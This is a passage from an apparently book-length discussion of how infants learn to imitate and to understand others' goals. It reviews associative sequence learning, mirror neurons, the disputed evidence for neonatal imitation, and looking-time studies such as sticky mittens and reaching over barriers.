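Heyes proposed the theory of associative sequence learning to explain how ordinary learning could solve the problem, even for faces. *Where do mirror neurons come from?* (Heyes, 2010) describes the process at the level of brain cells.

The observer begins with two sets of neurons. One set, in the superior temporal sulcus, responds to the sight of particular actions, such as picking up a raisin between finger and thumb. The other, in the premotor and parietal cortex, fires when the observer performs particular actions itself. Weak connections run between the two sets in no useful pattern, so a cell that responds to the sight of a finger-and-thumb grip may connect to the motor cells for both that grip and a whole-hand grip.

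An infant sometimes sees and does the same thing at about the same time. For example, she might push out her lips and see her father do it back. The cells for making the movement and the cells for seeing it are active together, so the connection between them gets stronger. After enough repetitions, seeing anyone push out their lips activates her own motor cells for the movement. She has linked the sight of the movement to the feeling of making it, even though she has never seen her own lips.

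The learning depends on contiguity and contingency. Contiguity means that the events occur close together in time. Contingency means that one event predicts the other, so that the second is more likely when the first has happened than when it hasn't. Suppose a father pushes out his lips in 30 percent of the moments just after his baby does it and in 2 percent of all other moments. Her movement predicts his, so a link can form. Another father smiles at his baby in 60 percent of moments, whatever she is doing. She will often see him smile while she is smiling, but her smile doesn't predict his, so she should learn little or nothing from the pairing. The better-known slogan "neurons that fire together wire together" requires only contiguity, unlike Heyes's theory.

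Infants seem to get plenty of experience that could link the sight of an action to the movement that produces it. *Mirror neurons* (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014), a long statement of the theory co-written by Heyes, cites studies in which infants spent much of their waking time watching their own hands. In face-to-face play, adults imitated infants about once a minute on average. With an hour of such play a day, that would come to some 1,800 imitations a month, spread over many gestures. Infants also get this experience from mirrors, from dancing or clapping along with someone, and from watching other people react to the same event. Sounds can make the link indirectly. A baby hears the same smack when she smacks her lips as when her brother does, so the sound can come to activate both the sight of the action and the movement. When an effect reliably follows an action, infants can learn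 the association in a few trials.

None of this requires the infant to know what an agent is. Heyes proposes that infants learn the way a dog learns to salivate at a bell, a kind of learning researchers have also found in bees and sea slugs. It links actions to whatever reliably accompanies them, whether or not the two match. If one child regularly lets go of a toy just as another takes it, the second child should learn to link the sight of releasing with the act of grasping. Most of the links an infant forms between her own movements and other people's will be matching ones only if the movements she sees while acting usually match her own.

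For faces, this makes the infant dependent on other people, or at least on mirrors. Heyes therefore argues that people inherit imitation largely through culture, as they do literacy, and she extends the idea to mindreading, another name for theory of mind. Cook and colleagues also compare imitation to reading. Literate adults have an area of the cortex that responds to written words, but writing is too recent for that area to have evolved for reading. Instead, learning to read shapes it from a general system for recognising objects. The comparison is more speculative for mindreading than for imitation, because a child could learn from her parents how to copy a smile and still need something else to work out what a smile means.

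### Mirror neurons

In 1992, researchers discovered neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys that fire both when the monkey performs an action, such as grasping, and when it watches someone else perform a similar one. The researchers later named these cells mirror neurons. The evidence in humans is mostly indirect. When Cook and colleagues wrote, only one study had reported recordings from single mirror neurons in people, but brain scans had shown that overlapping areas were active when people performed actions and when they watched them.

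Heyes thinks mirror neurons are ordinary motor neurons that have acquired a second trigger through associative learning. The usual explanation was that they evolved because they helped animals understand what others were doing. Some of the cells' more unusual responses support Heyes's view. After experimenters had used tools to pass food to monkeys, they found mirror neurons that responded to the sight of pliers gripping food. Others responded to the sound of tearing paper or crumpling plastic. Many of these cells responded more strongly to the tool or the sound than to the sight of a hand doing the same job. Monkeys can't have evolved a response specifically to pliers, but evolution might still have supplied an initial set of matches between observed and performed actions that experience then extended, so these findings do not rule out an innate contribution.

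Catmur and colleagues tested whether experience could reverse the matches between the movements people see and those they make. They used a magnetic coil to send single pulses to the part of the brain that controls the hand, and each pulse made the hand muscles twitch. In most people, a muscle twitches more while they watch someone else make the movement that muscle produces. For example, when a person sees an index finger move outwards, the muscle that moves her own index finger outwards twitches more. The researchers measured 44 people, picked the 16 with the clearest effect and randomly divided them into two groups of eight.

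Both groups then watched films of a hand moving its index or little finger, in 12 blocks of 72 trials. One group had to move the same finger as fast as possible. The other had to move the index finger when they saw the little finger move, and vice versa. The second group found this hard and took 450 milliseconds to react on average, compared with 275 for the group that copied, though they got faster with practice.

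A day later, the copying group's muscle responses were unchanged, but the other group's had reversed, so that seeing an index finger move now produced a larger twitch in the little-finger muscle. Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often. They differed only in how what they saw was related to what they did, so this difference must have caused the reversal, as Heyes's theory predicts. The groups were small and made up of people chosen for strong responses, but Cook and colleagues list similar results from several other experiments and methods.

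Training can also extend these responses beyond living bodies. In another experiment that Cook and colleagues describe, people spent about 50 minutes opening a hand whenever a robotic pincer opened and closing it whenever the pincer closed. Before training, they were less likely to automatically copy the pincer than a human hand. A day after training, they copied both equally. So the learning process doesn't seem to require that the observed object be alive or look alive.

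Two findings seem to conflict with a theory that requires people to see and do an action together. People sometimes get better at seeing a movement by practising it where they can't watch themselves. They also recognise their own walk, filmed as a pattern of moving dots, better than their friends' walks, although they rarely see themselves walk. Cook and colleagues reply that people may be using rhythm. In an experiment with animated faces, participants still recognised their own movements when the shapes were grossly distorted, but not when the timing was even slightly wrong. Since a rhythm is the same whether one sees it or feels it, a learner could use it to match some actions without first learning which muscle goes with which image.

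The finger experiments are good evidence that experience can change the links in adults. They are weaker evidence about where the links came from, because the participants had watched and used their hands for decades, and an innate link might also be changeable. Cook and colleagues argue that natural selection would probably have protected an adaptation for understanding others from being changed so easily. That is plausible but far from certain, and answering the question of origins requires evidence from infants.

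### Do newborns imitate?

According to *The Peer Model Advantage in Infants' Imitation of Familiar Gestures*, Meltzoff believes that the brain codes seen and felt movements in the same format from birth, so a newborn can detect that an adult's tongue movement is equivalent to one of her own. On his account, she also notices how her own acts go with her inner states, such as wanting or trying. Since other people act "like me", she comes to understand that they have inner states too.

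Meltzoff and Heyes both think that infants use their own actions to understand others, so neither account requires a full theory of agents at birth. They disagree about where the mapping between self and other comes from. Meltzoff thinks it is at least partly innate, while Heyes thinks that evolution supplied only eyes, muscles, a brain that connects them and a general ability to associate events. A newborn who reliably copied several facial gestures would be strong evidence for Meltzoff's view. Cook and colleagues accept that good evidence of working mirror neurons in newborns would contradict their own theory.

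In 1977, Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported this kind of copying. Infants two to three weeks old appeared to imitate adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their fingers. The first of their two experiments had only six infants, but the finding became a foundation for theories of social development. Similar reports followed, as did failures to replicate the finding. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes an early count of 76 tests of particular gestures, of which 28 found an effect. Tongue protrusion had the best record, with an effect in 12 of 23 tests, compared with 3 of 16 for mouth opening.

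Even the tongue result has another possible explanation. Young infants also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and lively music, which suggests that they may do it whenever something interests them. An adult's protruding tongue could be unusually interesting.

To test this properly, researchers need to know how often infants make a gesture when they see something else. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, recruited 106 infants and tested them at about one, three, six and nine weeks old. At each age, an adult presented eleven displays for a minute each, alternating 15 seconds of action with 15 seconds of stillness. Nine were gestures made with the face, hand or voice. In the other two, a spoon poked through a tube and a box opened, movements rather like those of a tongue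 and a mouth. For each gesture, the researchers could compare the infants' response to the matching display with their response to the other ten.

Oostenbroek and colleagues found no imitation of any gesture in the 64 infants with enough data to follow over time. Infants stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at a spoon, a hand or an adult making sounds, but they did so about as often at an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face as at a tongue. If the researchers had used mouth opening as their only comparison, as many earlier studies did, they would have reported imitation at one and nine weeks. With the happy face as the comparison, there was no effect at any age. Across nine gestures and four ages, infants made a gesture more often in response to that gesture than to at least one comparison in 14 of 36 cases, but never more often than to all ten.

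Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed eleven flaws in the 2016 study's design. Eleven displays in eleven minutes are a lot for a newborn, and earlier successful studies had used only one to four. Infants saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds, and some were drowsy or balancing on the adult's lap. Probably no newborn could have imitated two of the sounds. Only 25 of the 106 infants completed every display at every age.

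They also re-analysed the data and found significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. With the ages combined, the infants stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at the open mouth, happy face and sad face taken together. This can be true even if no single comparison with those three faces is significant, because averaging several comparisons makes a small difference easier to detect. So the two teams partly disagree about what should count as imitation. In *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis* (2018), Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues called the criticisms of their design post hoc. A later paper on the same infants, *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), called the re-analysis statistically liberal and reported that the infants' scores did not predict their early social behaviour.

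Even if the average difference is real, it concerns only one gesture. A newborn may find a tongue more exciting than a smile, and so could respond to it more without matching anything. Meltzoff's theory requires a mapping that covers several movements, and the 2016 data give no good evidence of one.

The wider literature has a similar problem. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, infants produced a gesture 0.68 standard deviations more often after just seeing it than in the comparison condition, a fairly large effect. But the results varied widely, and thirteen differences in method, including how long the adult showed the gesture and how the infant was held, did not explain the variation. Differences between research groups explained a good deal of it, with six of the sixteen groups consistently finding imitation.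 Small, imprecise studies also tended to report bigger effects, as one would expect if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

The length of the adult's demonstration is one example of how hard this is to settle. In the early count, infants in every failed tongue test had seen the gesture for less than 40 seconds, and every test in which they saw it for more than a minute succeeded. Short demonstrations could therefore explain the failures, but Davis and colleagues found no reliable effect of duration in their larger set. Their analysis was limited because many papers left out details that might matter, such as whether infants had already seen the experimenter's face. All seven authors had also worked on the 2016 study, so any effect of researchers' allegiance on results could apply to theirs.

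Researchers have continued to report imitation in newborns. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) tested 42 infants in their first three days and reported that they imitated a tongue movement, a head tilt and finger gestures. Davis and colleagues object that the experimenters had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating. Demonstrations averaged 192 seconds for one gesture and 359 for another, and an experimenter who stops after seeing a match will tend to find matches. As of May 2026, a large replication by the ManyBabies group of laboratories was still to come.

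On present evidence, a general ability to imitate at birth looks unlikely. That removes the best argument for an innate mapping, but it doesn't prove that infants learn the mapping by association, since an innate ability could mature after birth, as teeth do.

Mothers who copy their babies' facial expressions more have babies who mimic faces more at four months, but an inherited sociability might explain both. A better test is to change what infants experience. In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) gave families of four-month-olds a toy book for two weeks. Each book had a mirror, but in half of them it was covered. According to the parents, infants with uncovered mirrors looked at themselves for about 18 minutes a day, and the others for under 7.

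The infants then watched films of other babies moving their mouths or eyebrows. Those who had trained with mirrors showed more activity over the right side of the brain, in the region that controls and senses the face. But their facial muscles did not mimic the films any more than before, and neither group showed reliable mimicry. Of the 52 infants with brain recordings, 34 had no usable recording from before the training, so Richmond and colleagues filled the gaps with group averages. A comparison using only the later recordings gave the same result. The mirrors probably had some effect, but the infants may have learned only a loose association between moving their faces and seeing a face. Heyes's theory requires links between particular expressions and particular muscles, which this experiment did not find.

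### What a movement is for

An observer with perfect links could see the walker in the corridor step left and activate her own command for stepping left. She could then copy the step, but she still would not know whether the walker wanted box A, was avoiding box B or was just pacing while on the phone.

Monkeys' mirror neurons have similar limitations. In studies that Cook and colleagues review, 64 percent of the cells responded more strongly to grasps in one direction, either left to right or right to left, and 74 percent responded differently depending on the viewpoint. Neither direction nor viewpoint changes the goal of the grasp. Some cells fire both when the monkey watches an experimenter put food down for it and when it picks up food to eat, although the two actions have different goals. A monkey that used its own response to infer the experimenter's goal would wrongly conclude that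 the experimenter wanted to eat.

In one experiment, some neurons fired when a monkey saw someone grasp food to eat it, and others fired when the person grasped something to place it in a container. The grasp was the same in both cases, which led many researchers to think that the cells represented the person's intention. But Heyes points out that the container was present on every placing trial and absent on every eating trial. The monkeys could have learned to associate the grasp with one response when they saw a container and with another when they didn't.

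Rats similarly learn to respond to the same sound differently depending on context. Cook and colleagues describe an experiment in which a tone was followed by an electric shock in a chamber that smelled of coconut, and by food in one that smelled of aniseed. The rats learned to freeze at the tone in the first chamber and look for food in the second. They didn't need to attribute an intention to the tone to learn this.

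The best reply on behalf of associative learning is that an infant can associate her movements with their results as well as with their appearance. She has often grasped a biscuit and usually then put it in her mouth. When she sees her brother's hand close around one, the sight activates her own command for grasping, which in turn activates the expected result, so she expects him to eat. A container, a full stomach or an empty plate could change this expectation, just as the smell of the chamber did for the rats. With enough such associations, her predictions might look very much like goal attribution.

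Not every result of an action is its goal, though. If an infant knocks over a cup every time she reaches for a rattle, her reach predicts a falling cup as well as it predicts getting the rattle. Something has to mark the rattle as the goal. It might be the pleasure of getting it, or the fact that she keeps trying until she has it and then stops. She has access to both in her own case, so her own actions are useful examples with the goal already labelled, like the demonstrations that Schwarzer and colleagues gave their network.

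But all of the examples come from one agent, the infant herself. To use them on her brother, she has to assume that he pursues what he wants in roughly the way she does. If he were like the walker with a negative β, who steps away from the box she wants, the infant would infer the opposite of what he wants, and she couldn't discover the mistake from his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. The infant can interpret other people's actions because she assumes that they plan much as she does, and she can't have learned this assumption from watching them.

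In Meltzoff's theory, this step is an inference from "he acts like me" to "he has states like mine". *Neonatal Imitation* defends a simpler alternative in which the infant never thinks about the similarity. Her experience of acting towards goals shapes what she perceives, so she simply sees her brother's reach as aimed at the biscuit. Associative learning could produce much the same effect through stimulus generalisation, animals' tendency to respond to a new stimulus in proportion to its resemblance to one they know. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light will also peck, less eagerly, at a bluish one. Similarly, an infant who has learned what follows from her own reach will expect something similar from any reach that looks enough like it.

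A learner that uses itself as a model still needs a prior, but it may need only the general assumption that similar things have similar consequences. That assumption would work well for creatures that resemble the learner and have similar needs, but would help much less with bodies that move in unfamiliar ways or wants the learner has never had. If infants learn this way, they should make sense of an action only after they have some experience of performing it. In one test of this prediction, psychologists gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys before they could grasp.

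## Do infants have to act before they understand others' actions?

Three-month-olds can't say what they expect someone to do, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In the usual procedure, called habituation, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until she loses interest, which researchers commonly define as looking for half as long as she did at first. They then show her two new events, one at a time, that each change the old one in a different way. If she looks longer at one of them, that change probably mattered more to her.

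Looking is an indirect measure of what infants expect. An infant may stare at an event because it conflicts with what she expected, or just because the colours or movements are new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies and found that both kinds of novelty affect looking. A good experiment therefore makes the unexpected event look as familiar as possible.

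### Two toys that change places

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published a test similar to the swapped boxes in the corridor. An infant watches a person reach for a teddy bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Once the infant has habituated, the toys change places. On some trials, the person now reaches right for the bear. On others, the person reaches left as before but grasps the ball. An infant who had noticed only the movement should look longer at the reach to the right. If she saw the original reach as aimed at the bear, she should look longer when the person takes the ball.

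Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person took the ball. Nine-month-olds did not look longer when an arm-sized inanimate object, rather than a person, touched the toy, so they were not just tracking which toy something had touched.

Three-month-olds usually look equally at both events. They also can't yet reach for things and pick them up, which most infants learn to do between four and six months. Infants therefore start reaching at about the same age as they start to see other people's reaches as aimed at objects. One ability might produce the other, or both might develop as the brain matures. To find out, researchers needed to give some infants early experience of reaching.

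### Sticky mittens

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, used Velcro mittens to help infants pick up toys. Each infant sat at a table with a small bear and a small ball, first with bare hands for three minutes and then in the mittens for 200 seconds. The mittens had Velcro on the palms and the toys had the matching side, so infants could pick one up with a clumsy swipe. Sommerville and colleagues randomly assigned 15 infants to do this before Woodward's test and 15 to do it afterwards. In the test, the person wore a similar mitten and reached for larger versions of the same toys.

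Of the infants who had used the mittens first, 11 of 15 looked longer when the person took the new toy, compared with 4 of 15 in the other group. Since the groups were the same age and differed only in the order of the tasks, maturation can't easily explain the difference. The effect was stronger in infants who had spent more of their mitten time looking at a toy while touching it (a correlation of 0.57). It did not reliably correlate with how long they had looked at the toys overall, or with how much they had handled them with bare hands. Watching the person reach first did not make infants better at handling the toys. These results are what one would expect if infants come to understand other people's actions through their own, as both Heyes and Meltzoff believe.

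In *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward (2014) then compared 30 three-month-olds who acted with 30 who watched someone else act. Acting had an effect that watching did not. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) reviewed 17 mittens studies in *The sticky mittens paradigm* and counted six independent samples in which the training changed how infants saw other people's actions. In one of these samples, trained four-month-olds showed a brain response to a grasping hand that researchers had previously seen only in infants of five or six months.

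The same review found little good evidence that the mittens teach infants to reach. A later preregistered experiment, *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), gave 96 Swedish three-month-olds two weeks of mittens training, two weeks of watching, or no training. The mittens did not improve reaching. If infants understand reaching after a few minutes in mittens, this is probably not because they have become better at it. They may instead have learned from what happened when they touched the toys.

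Whatever the trained infants learned was also narrow, since they passed Woodward's test only if the person wore the same kind of mitten and reached for the toys from the training. Researchers who doubt the importance of motor experience take this as a sign that the infants had not acquired a general idea of goals. The narrowness is less of a problem for Heyes's theory, because an associative learner with 200 seconds of experience should expect similar results only from very similar events. But it counts against the idea that an infant discovers what a goal is by acting and immediately applies it to everybody.

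Sommerville and colleagues themselves suggested another explanation. Perhaps the infants learned that a mitten makes a toy move, and so paid more attention to which toy the mitten touched. If so, the infants learned about a cause, and acting was just one way to observe it.

### Reaching over a barrier that is no longer there

Some psychologists think that infants understand actions without drawing on their own. According to György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, infants relate a movement to its result and to the obstacles in its way, and assume that an agent takes the most efficient route available. Given any two of the three, they can infer the third. If a walker makes a detour around a pillar, an infant can infer that her goal is on the far side. If the infant sees the detour and where it leads but not what is in the way, the infant can infer that there is an obstacle. Gergely and Csibra call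 this the teleological stance. On their theory, an infant can do this without attributing desires or beliefs to the walker, and without being able to walk.

In an experiment that Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues published in 1995, 12-month-olds watched a figure jump over a barrier to get somewhere. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the figure still jumped than if it went straight there. By ten months, infants also seem to infer that an agent prefers one thing to another if it goes to more trouble to get it. This inference resembles the inverse planning in the corridor.

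The expectation of efficiency is an assumption about how agents turn goals into actions. An observer needs this assumption to infer goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't be derived from behaviour alone. If infants have it before they can perform the actions they are watching, they did not get it from performing those actions.

In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested 152 three-month-olds who had no mittens training. In most of their five experiments, infants watched films of a person reaching over a barrier for a ball, with her hand rising higher when the barrier was higher. After the infants had habituated, the barrier disappeared, and the person reached either straight for the ball or in the same high arc as before. The arc was more familiar, but it now took more effort than necessary.

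In the first experiment, the person wore a glove and picked the ball up. The infants looked at the arc for 18.0 seconds on average and at the straight reach for 16.8, a difference that could easily be chance. When the person's hand was bare, the infants looked a little longer at the arc, for 9.7 seconds compared with 8.0. These two results did not differ reliably. But when Liu and colleagues added an earlier experiment in which the person wore a mitten, they found that the preference for the arc grew as more of the hand became visible. The mittens in the earlier research may have made reaching harder for infants to recognise.

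In the third experiment, the person only touched the ball with her fingertips, and it lit up and made a soft sound. The infants now looked clearly longer at the pointless arc (15.4 seconds) than at the straight reach (12.4 seconds). A control group saw the same reaches, but with the barrier behind the ball, where it blocked nothing, so the arc had been inefficient from the start. These infants looked slightly less at the arc (8.8 seconds) than at the straight reach (10.1 seconds). So the infants in the main group were not just attracted to curved movements.

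The effect disappeared when the hand stopped two centimetres short of the ball and the ball lit up half a second later. Adults and older infants don't see such an event as one thing causing another. Liu and colleagues repeated this comparison with 52 new infants, using a preregistered plan and researchers who did not know which films each infant was seeing. When the hand touched the ball, the infants looked at the arced reach for 12.2 seconds and the straight reach for 7.8. When it stopped short, they looked at the arced reach for 11.4 seconds and the straight reach for 12.9, with no reliable difference.

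Liu and colleagues conclude that infants who can't yet reach see people as agents who act to change things. They suggest that ordinary grasping is hard for a three-month-old to understand because the object's weight and the force of the grip are invisible. A light that comes on at a touch is much clearer. Velcro might help for the same reason, since it simplifies picking up a toy to the hand touching the toy and the toy coming with it.

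A reviewer of the study proposed a more modest interpretation. The infants had watched a hand arc over a barrier. When they saw the same movement without the barrier, they may have looked longer because its absence was the most obvious change, not because they expected the person to save effort. But infants noticed the missing barrier only when the touch appeared to cause the light, so they must at least have connected the obstacle with the effect of the action. To find out whether infants compare how much effort actions take, researchers would have to vary how inefficient a reach is, or compare solid walls with arches that a hand could pass through.

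### A bear or a place on the left?

Three-month-olds fail Woodward's test, which they should pass if they understand that people act for a purpose. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, point out that the person in this test always reaches for the same toy in the same place. She might want that toy, or she might want to touch whatever is in that place. Adults assume she wants the toy because they know that people usually reach for things and not for places. An infant who doesn't know this can't tell which goal she has.

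Suppose that people go for what they want nine times in ten, and that an infant initially thinks the bear and the place are equally likely to be a person's goal. While the bear stays on the left, every reach fits both explanations equally well, so she learns nothing about which one he wants. If the bear sometimes moves to the middle and the person follows it, each reach to the middle is nine times as likely if he wants the bear as if he wants the left-hand place. Three such reaches raise the odds that he wants the bear to 729 to 1. A six-month-old who already thinks a toy is nine times as likely as a place to be the goal of a reach would expect him to go for the bear even without this evidence.

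Woo and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with three-month-olds. Every film showed toys that changed colour when touched, with the sound of a bell, so that the effect of the action was clear. The experiments differed in the evidence the infants saw before the test. The researchers reported 117 infants, although 21 took part in both of the last two experiments. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

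| What the infants saw before the test | Person then touches a different toy | Person then goes to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one toy in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reaches for one toy in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reaches for two toys in one place | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Reaches for two toys in one place, with a new arm path at the test | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Hand falls on one toy in two places | 11.4 | 11.6 |

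The first row is Woodward's test with lights and a bell added, and the infants still showed no preference. In the second experiment, one toy moved between two places and the person always reached for it. At the test, that toy was in a third place, where he had never reached, and the other toy was in one of the two familiar places. Infants looked longer when he touched the other toy, although they had often seen him reach to that place.

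In the third experiment, the person always reached to one side, whichever of two toys was there. Infants now looked longer when he reached somewhere else, even though he touched a familiar toy there. They might have been remembering his arm's movement, so in the fourth experiment the person sat at one side of the room at first and in the middle during the test. His arm took a new path on every test trial, and infants still looked longer when it went to a new place.

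The fifth experiment controlled for the possibility that infants had noticed only which toy a hand touched, without taking the touch as anyone's goal. Woo and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a limp hand. The person looked away, his arm fell, and the back of his hand landed on the toy, which changed colour as usual. The infants showed no preference between the two test events. The amount of attention they had paid to the toys did not explain the difference from the second experiment.

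Woo and colleagues call the infants "open-minded". On this view, three-month-olds assume that an action has a goal without assuming what kind, and they can work out the kind from no more than 14 reaches. They learn later that people usually reach for objects and walk to places. This would make the built-in part fairly small, but it is still one of the four candidate priors, that behaviour comes from goals.

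The control with the limp hand is the most important part of the argument, but it changed three things at once: where the person was looking, how the arm moved and which side of the hand touched the toy. Any of these could explain the difference. An infant who had often seen an open hand close on something a person was looking at might have learned to pay attention to such events without any idea of a goal. The statistical evidence for differences between experiments is also modest. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.049 for the first experiment against the second and 0.034 for the second against the fifth. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The first experiment took place in a laboratory, but because of the pandemic the others took place over video calls, with different actors and toys. Further analyses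 suggested that these changes did not explain the results, but a direct repetition in one setting would be more convincing.

### Pooling the evidence

Single experiments on infants are usually small, so Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, combined the individual looking times of 650 infants aged two to four months, from 30 conditions in eight papers. Eighteen conditions used Woodward's test or a close variant, and twelve used the barrier test. Liu and Almeida then examined which differences between the conditions best predicted the infants' looking behavior after controlling for age.

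What mattered most in Woodward's test was whether infants had seen unambiguous evidence of the goal, and in the barrier test it was whether the action visibly changed something on contact. Liu and Almeida conclude that such abstract features of an action matter more than whether the infant has practised it. On this view, mittens help by making the cause and the goal clearer, and infants don't need them if the actions they see are clear enough.

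The *Supplemental Materials for the manuscript Knowing before doing* give a more mixed picture. In Woodward's test, the estimated effect of unambiguous evidence was more than three times that of mittens training (3.4 compared with 1.0), and the range of plausible values for mittens included zero. In the barrier test, however, mittens had nearly as large an effect as visible contact (1.8 compared with 2.2), and both were clearly above zero. A more complicated statistical model, which allowed for similarities between experiments in the same paper, left all these effects uncertain, but a formal comparison favoured the simpler model.

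The estimates for Woodward's test also depend on very few conditions. Only three of the 18 gave unambiguous evidence of a goal, and two of those came from experiments by Woo and colleagues, including Liu. Only three of the 18 involved mittens training. In one of these, Gerson and Woodward tested whether the training would carry over to a new context, and it did not do so broadly. Including that condition lowers the estimated effect of mittens training, but does not show that the training fails when it matches the test. The original experiment by Sommerville and colleagues is not among the eight papers. All twelve barrier conditions came from two papers, both with Spelke as an author.

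Another objection, which Sommerville and colleagues raised in 2005, is that if mittens teach only about causes, an infant should learn as much by watching someone else pick up toys with Velcro. Gerson and Woodward found that watching did not have the same effect as acting. The best reply is that a three-month-old notices what happens to a toy stuck to her own hand but may easily miss what happens to one across the table. Liu and colleagues used light and sound to make the effect hard to miss, and their infants needed no training. Acting is therefore probably a particularly good way for an infant to notice what actions do, but not the only way.

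### Does an infant know her own goals?

The theory that infants learn about other people's goals from their own also has a conceptual problem. Woo and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 paper by Saxe, Carey and Kanwisher, ask how an infant comes to understand her own goals. If all she experiences is light, sound and the feeling of movement, then "I am trying to get the rattle" is as much an interpretation as "he is trying to get the biscuit". If she needs the idea of a goal to interpret her own experience, she can't get the idea from that experience.

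One reply is that an infant's pleasure and persistence could mark the rattle as special without any prior understanding of goals. This is enough for a learner that only needs to predict what will follow a movement. But it may not give her the idea that another person wants something, because she doesn't feel her brother's pleasure when he gets his biscuit. She still has to assume that he feels pleasure as she does, and acting does not teach her that.

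Robson and Kuhlmeier also raise a related difficulty: infants seem to understand many actions they have never performed, such as jumping over barriers or climbing a hill, which they appear to see as an attempt to reach the top. Small experiments have even found that three-month-olds attribute goals to a non-human agent, but these results are fragile. Liu and Almeida's main analysis excluded 14 of the 36 infants in the paper that reported them, because each had an unusually large influence on the estimates.

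### What older infants do with their hands tied

Even if infants don't need to act before they begin to understand others' actions, they might still use movements they have learned to interpret the same movements in other people. Earlier studies usually compared infants who had a skill with infants without it, but practising a skill also gives an infant many chances to see it. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants' Processing of Other People's Manual Actions*, tried to separate the effects of doing and seeing by temporarily preventing infants from making a movement they already knew.

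Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff taped together the thumb and first two fingers of each of the infants' hands and covered the hands with mittens, so that the infants could not form a grip. Each of the 48 infants had one set of trials with their hands taped and one with their hands free. In each trial, an experimenter slowly moved her hand down the stem of a Y-shaped chute, which had a large object at the end of one arm and a small object at the end of the other. She held her fingers either wide apart, as if to pick up the large object, or pinched together, as if to pick up the small one. The researchers measured which object the infants looked at before her hand turned left or right.

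If infants use their own motor system to work out where a hand is going, taping their fingers should make this harder. On average, taping made no difference. But when their hands were taped, infants whose parents rated their fine motor skills more highly shifted their gaze further away from the matching object (p = 0.017), especially when the experimenter used the more difficult pinching grip. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff suggest that skilled infants rely more on their own motor system, so interfering with it hinders them more.

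This evidence for a role of the motor system is interesting but not strong. Even with free hands, the infants showed no overall preference for the matching object, so it isn't clear that they were using the grip to predict anything. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff suggest afterwards that opposite preferences for the two grips may have cancelled out, but say this needs further testing. They also did not test infants whose hands were taped in a way that left the grip free, which would show whether the tape itself changed where infants looked. Since 12-month-olds have been grasping things for half their lives, the result could not show that they needed to grasp before they could understand grasping. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff don't claim this, and think that motor, visual and conceptual learning probably all contribute.

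Bertenthal and Boyer (2025), in *Human infants' perception and understanding of others' actions*, reviewed 25 years of research on the connection between acting and understanding and called the field "somewhat stagnant". They think researchers have viewed this connection too much in terms of motor development, and would rather study it as one part of a larger system of abilities that change together. If infants map what they see onto their own bodies, they should find human actions easier to understand, whereas a general idea of a goal should apply to any agent. Much of the evidence suggests that infants treat human and non-human actions differently, but Bertenthal and Boyer find methodological problems and alternative explanations that nobody has fully addressed, so the evidence does not yet settle which account is right.

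### Looking ahead and looking back

Woodward's test measures how long infants look after the hand has reached the toy. With an eye tracker, researchers can measure where infants look while the hand is still moving. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy the person had reached for before, even after it had been moved. These infants seemed to predict the reach from the person's goal, like the observer in the corridor who knows that the walker wants box A.

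Two laboratories failed to confirm this. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) reports five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds in one laboratory and a study of 104 people, including 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults, in the other. The agents included human hands and animated figures. In every experiment, infants looked along the old path rather than ahead to the old toy in its new place. One experiment directly repeated Cannon and Woodward's and did not reproduce the result.

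An infant's failure to look ahead doesn't prove that she lacks any idea of goals, because looking ahead is harder than looking longer afterwards. She has to work out in a second or two what the new arrangement means for the moving hand. To look longer afterwards, she only has to notice that something has changed, and she can take her time.

Even so, it raises doubts about the stronger claims about three-month-olds. If infants can predict at three months that a person will go for the same toy again, we would expect them to use that prediction nine months later. They may only remember which toy went with the hand and notice when the pairing changes. Long looks alone are consistent with both explanations. In the corridor, the observer that counted steps would also notice the next morning that the walker had opened a different box, if it had recorded which box she usually opened.

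### Three months of watching

The studies of infants who can't yet reach are good evidence against the claim that an infant has to reach for objects successfully before she can see other people's reaches as aimed at something. They don't show that infants are born with this ability. The infants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues were 107 days old on average. An infant that age who saw only 50 reaches a day would have seen more than 5,000. She could have learned from these that hands usually go straight to things but go around obstacles, and that things change when hands touch them.

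Liu and colleagues accept this possibility. They write that the basic abilities might instead develop before birth and guide infants the first time they see someone act. They add that nobody has shown a newborn of any species attributing causal powers to an agent.

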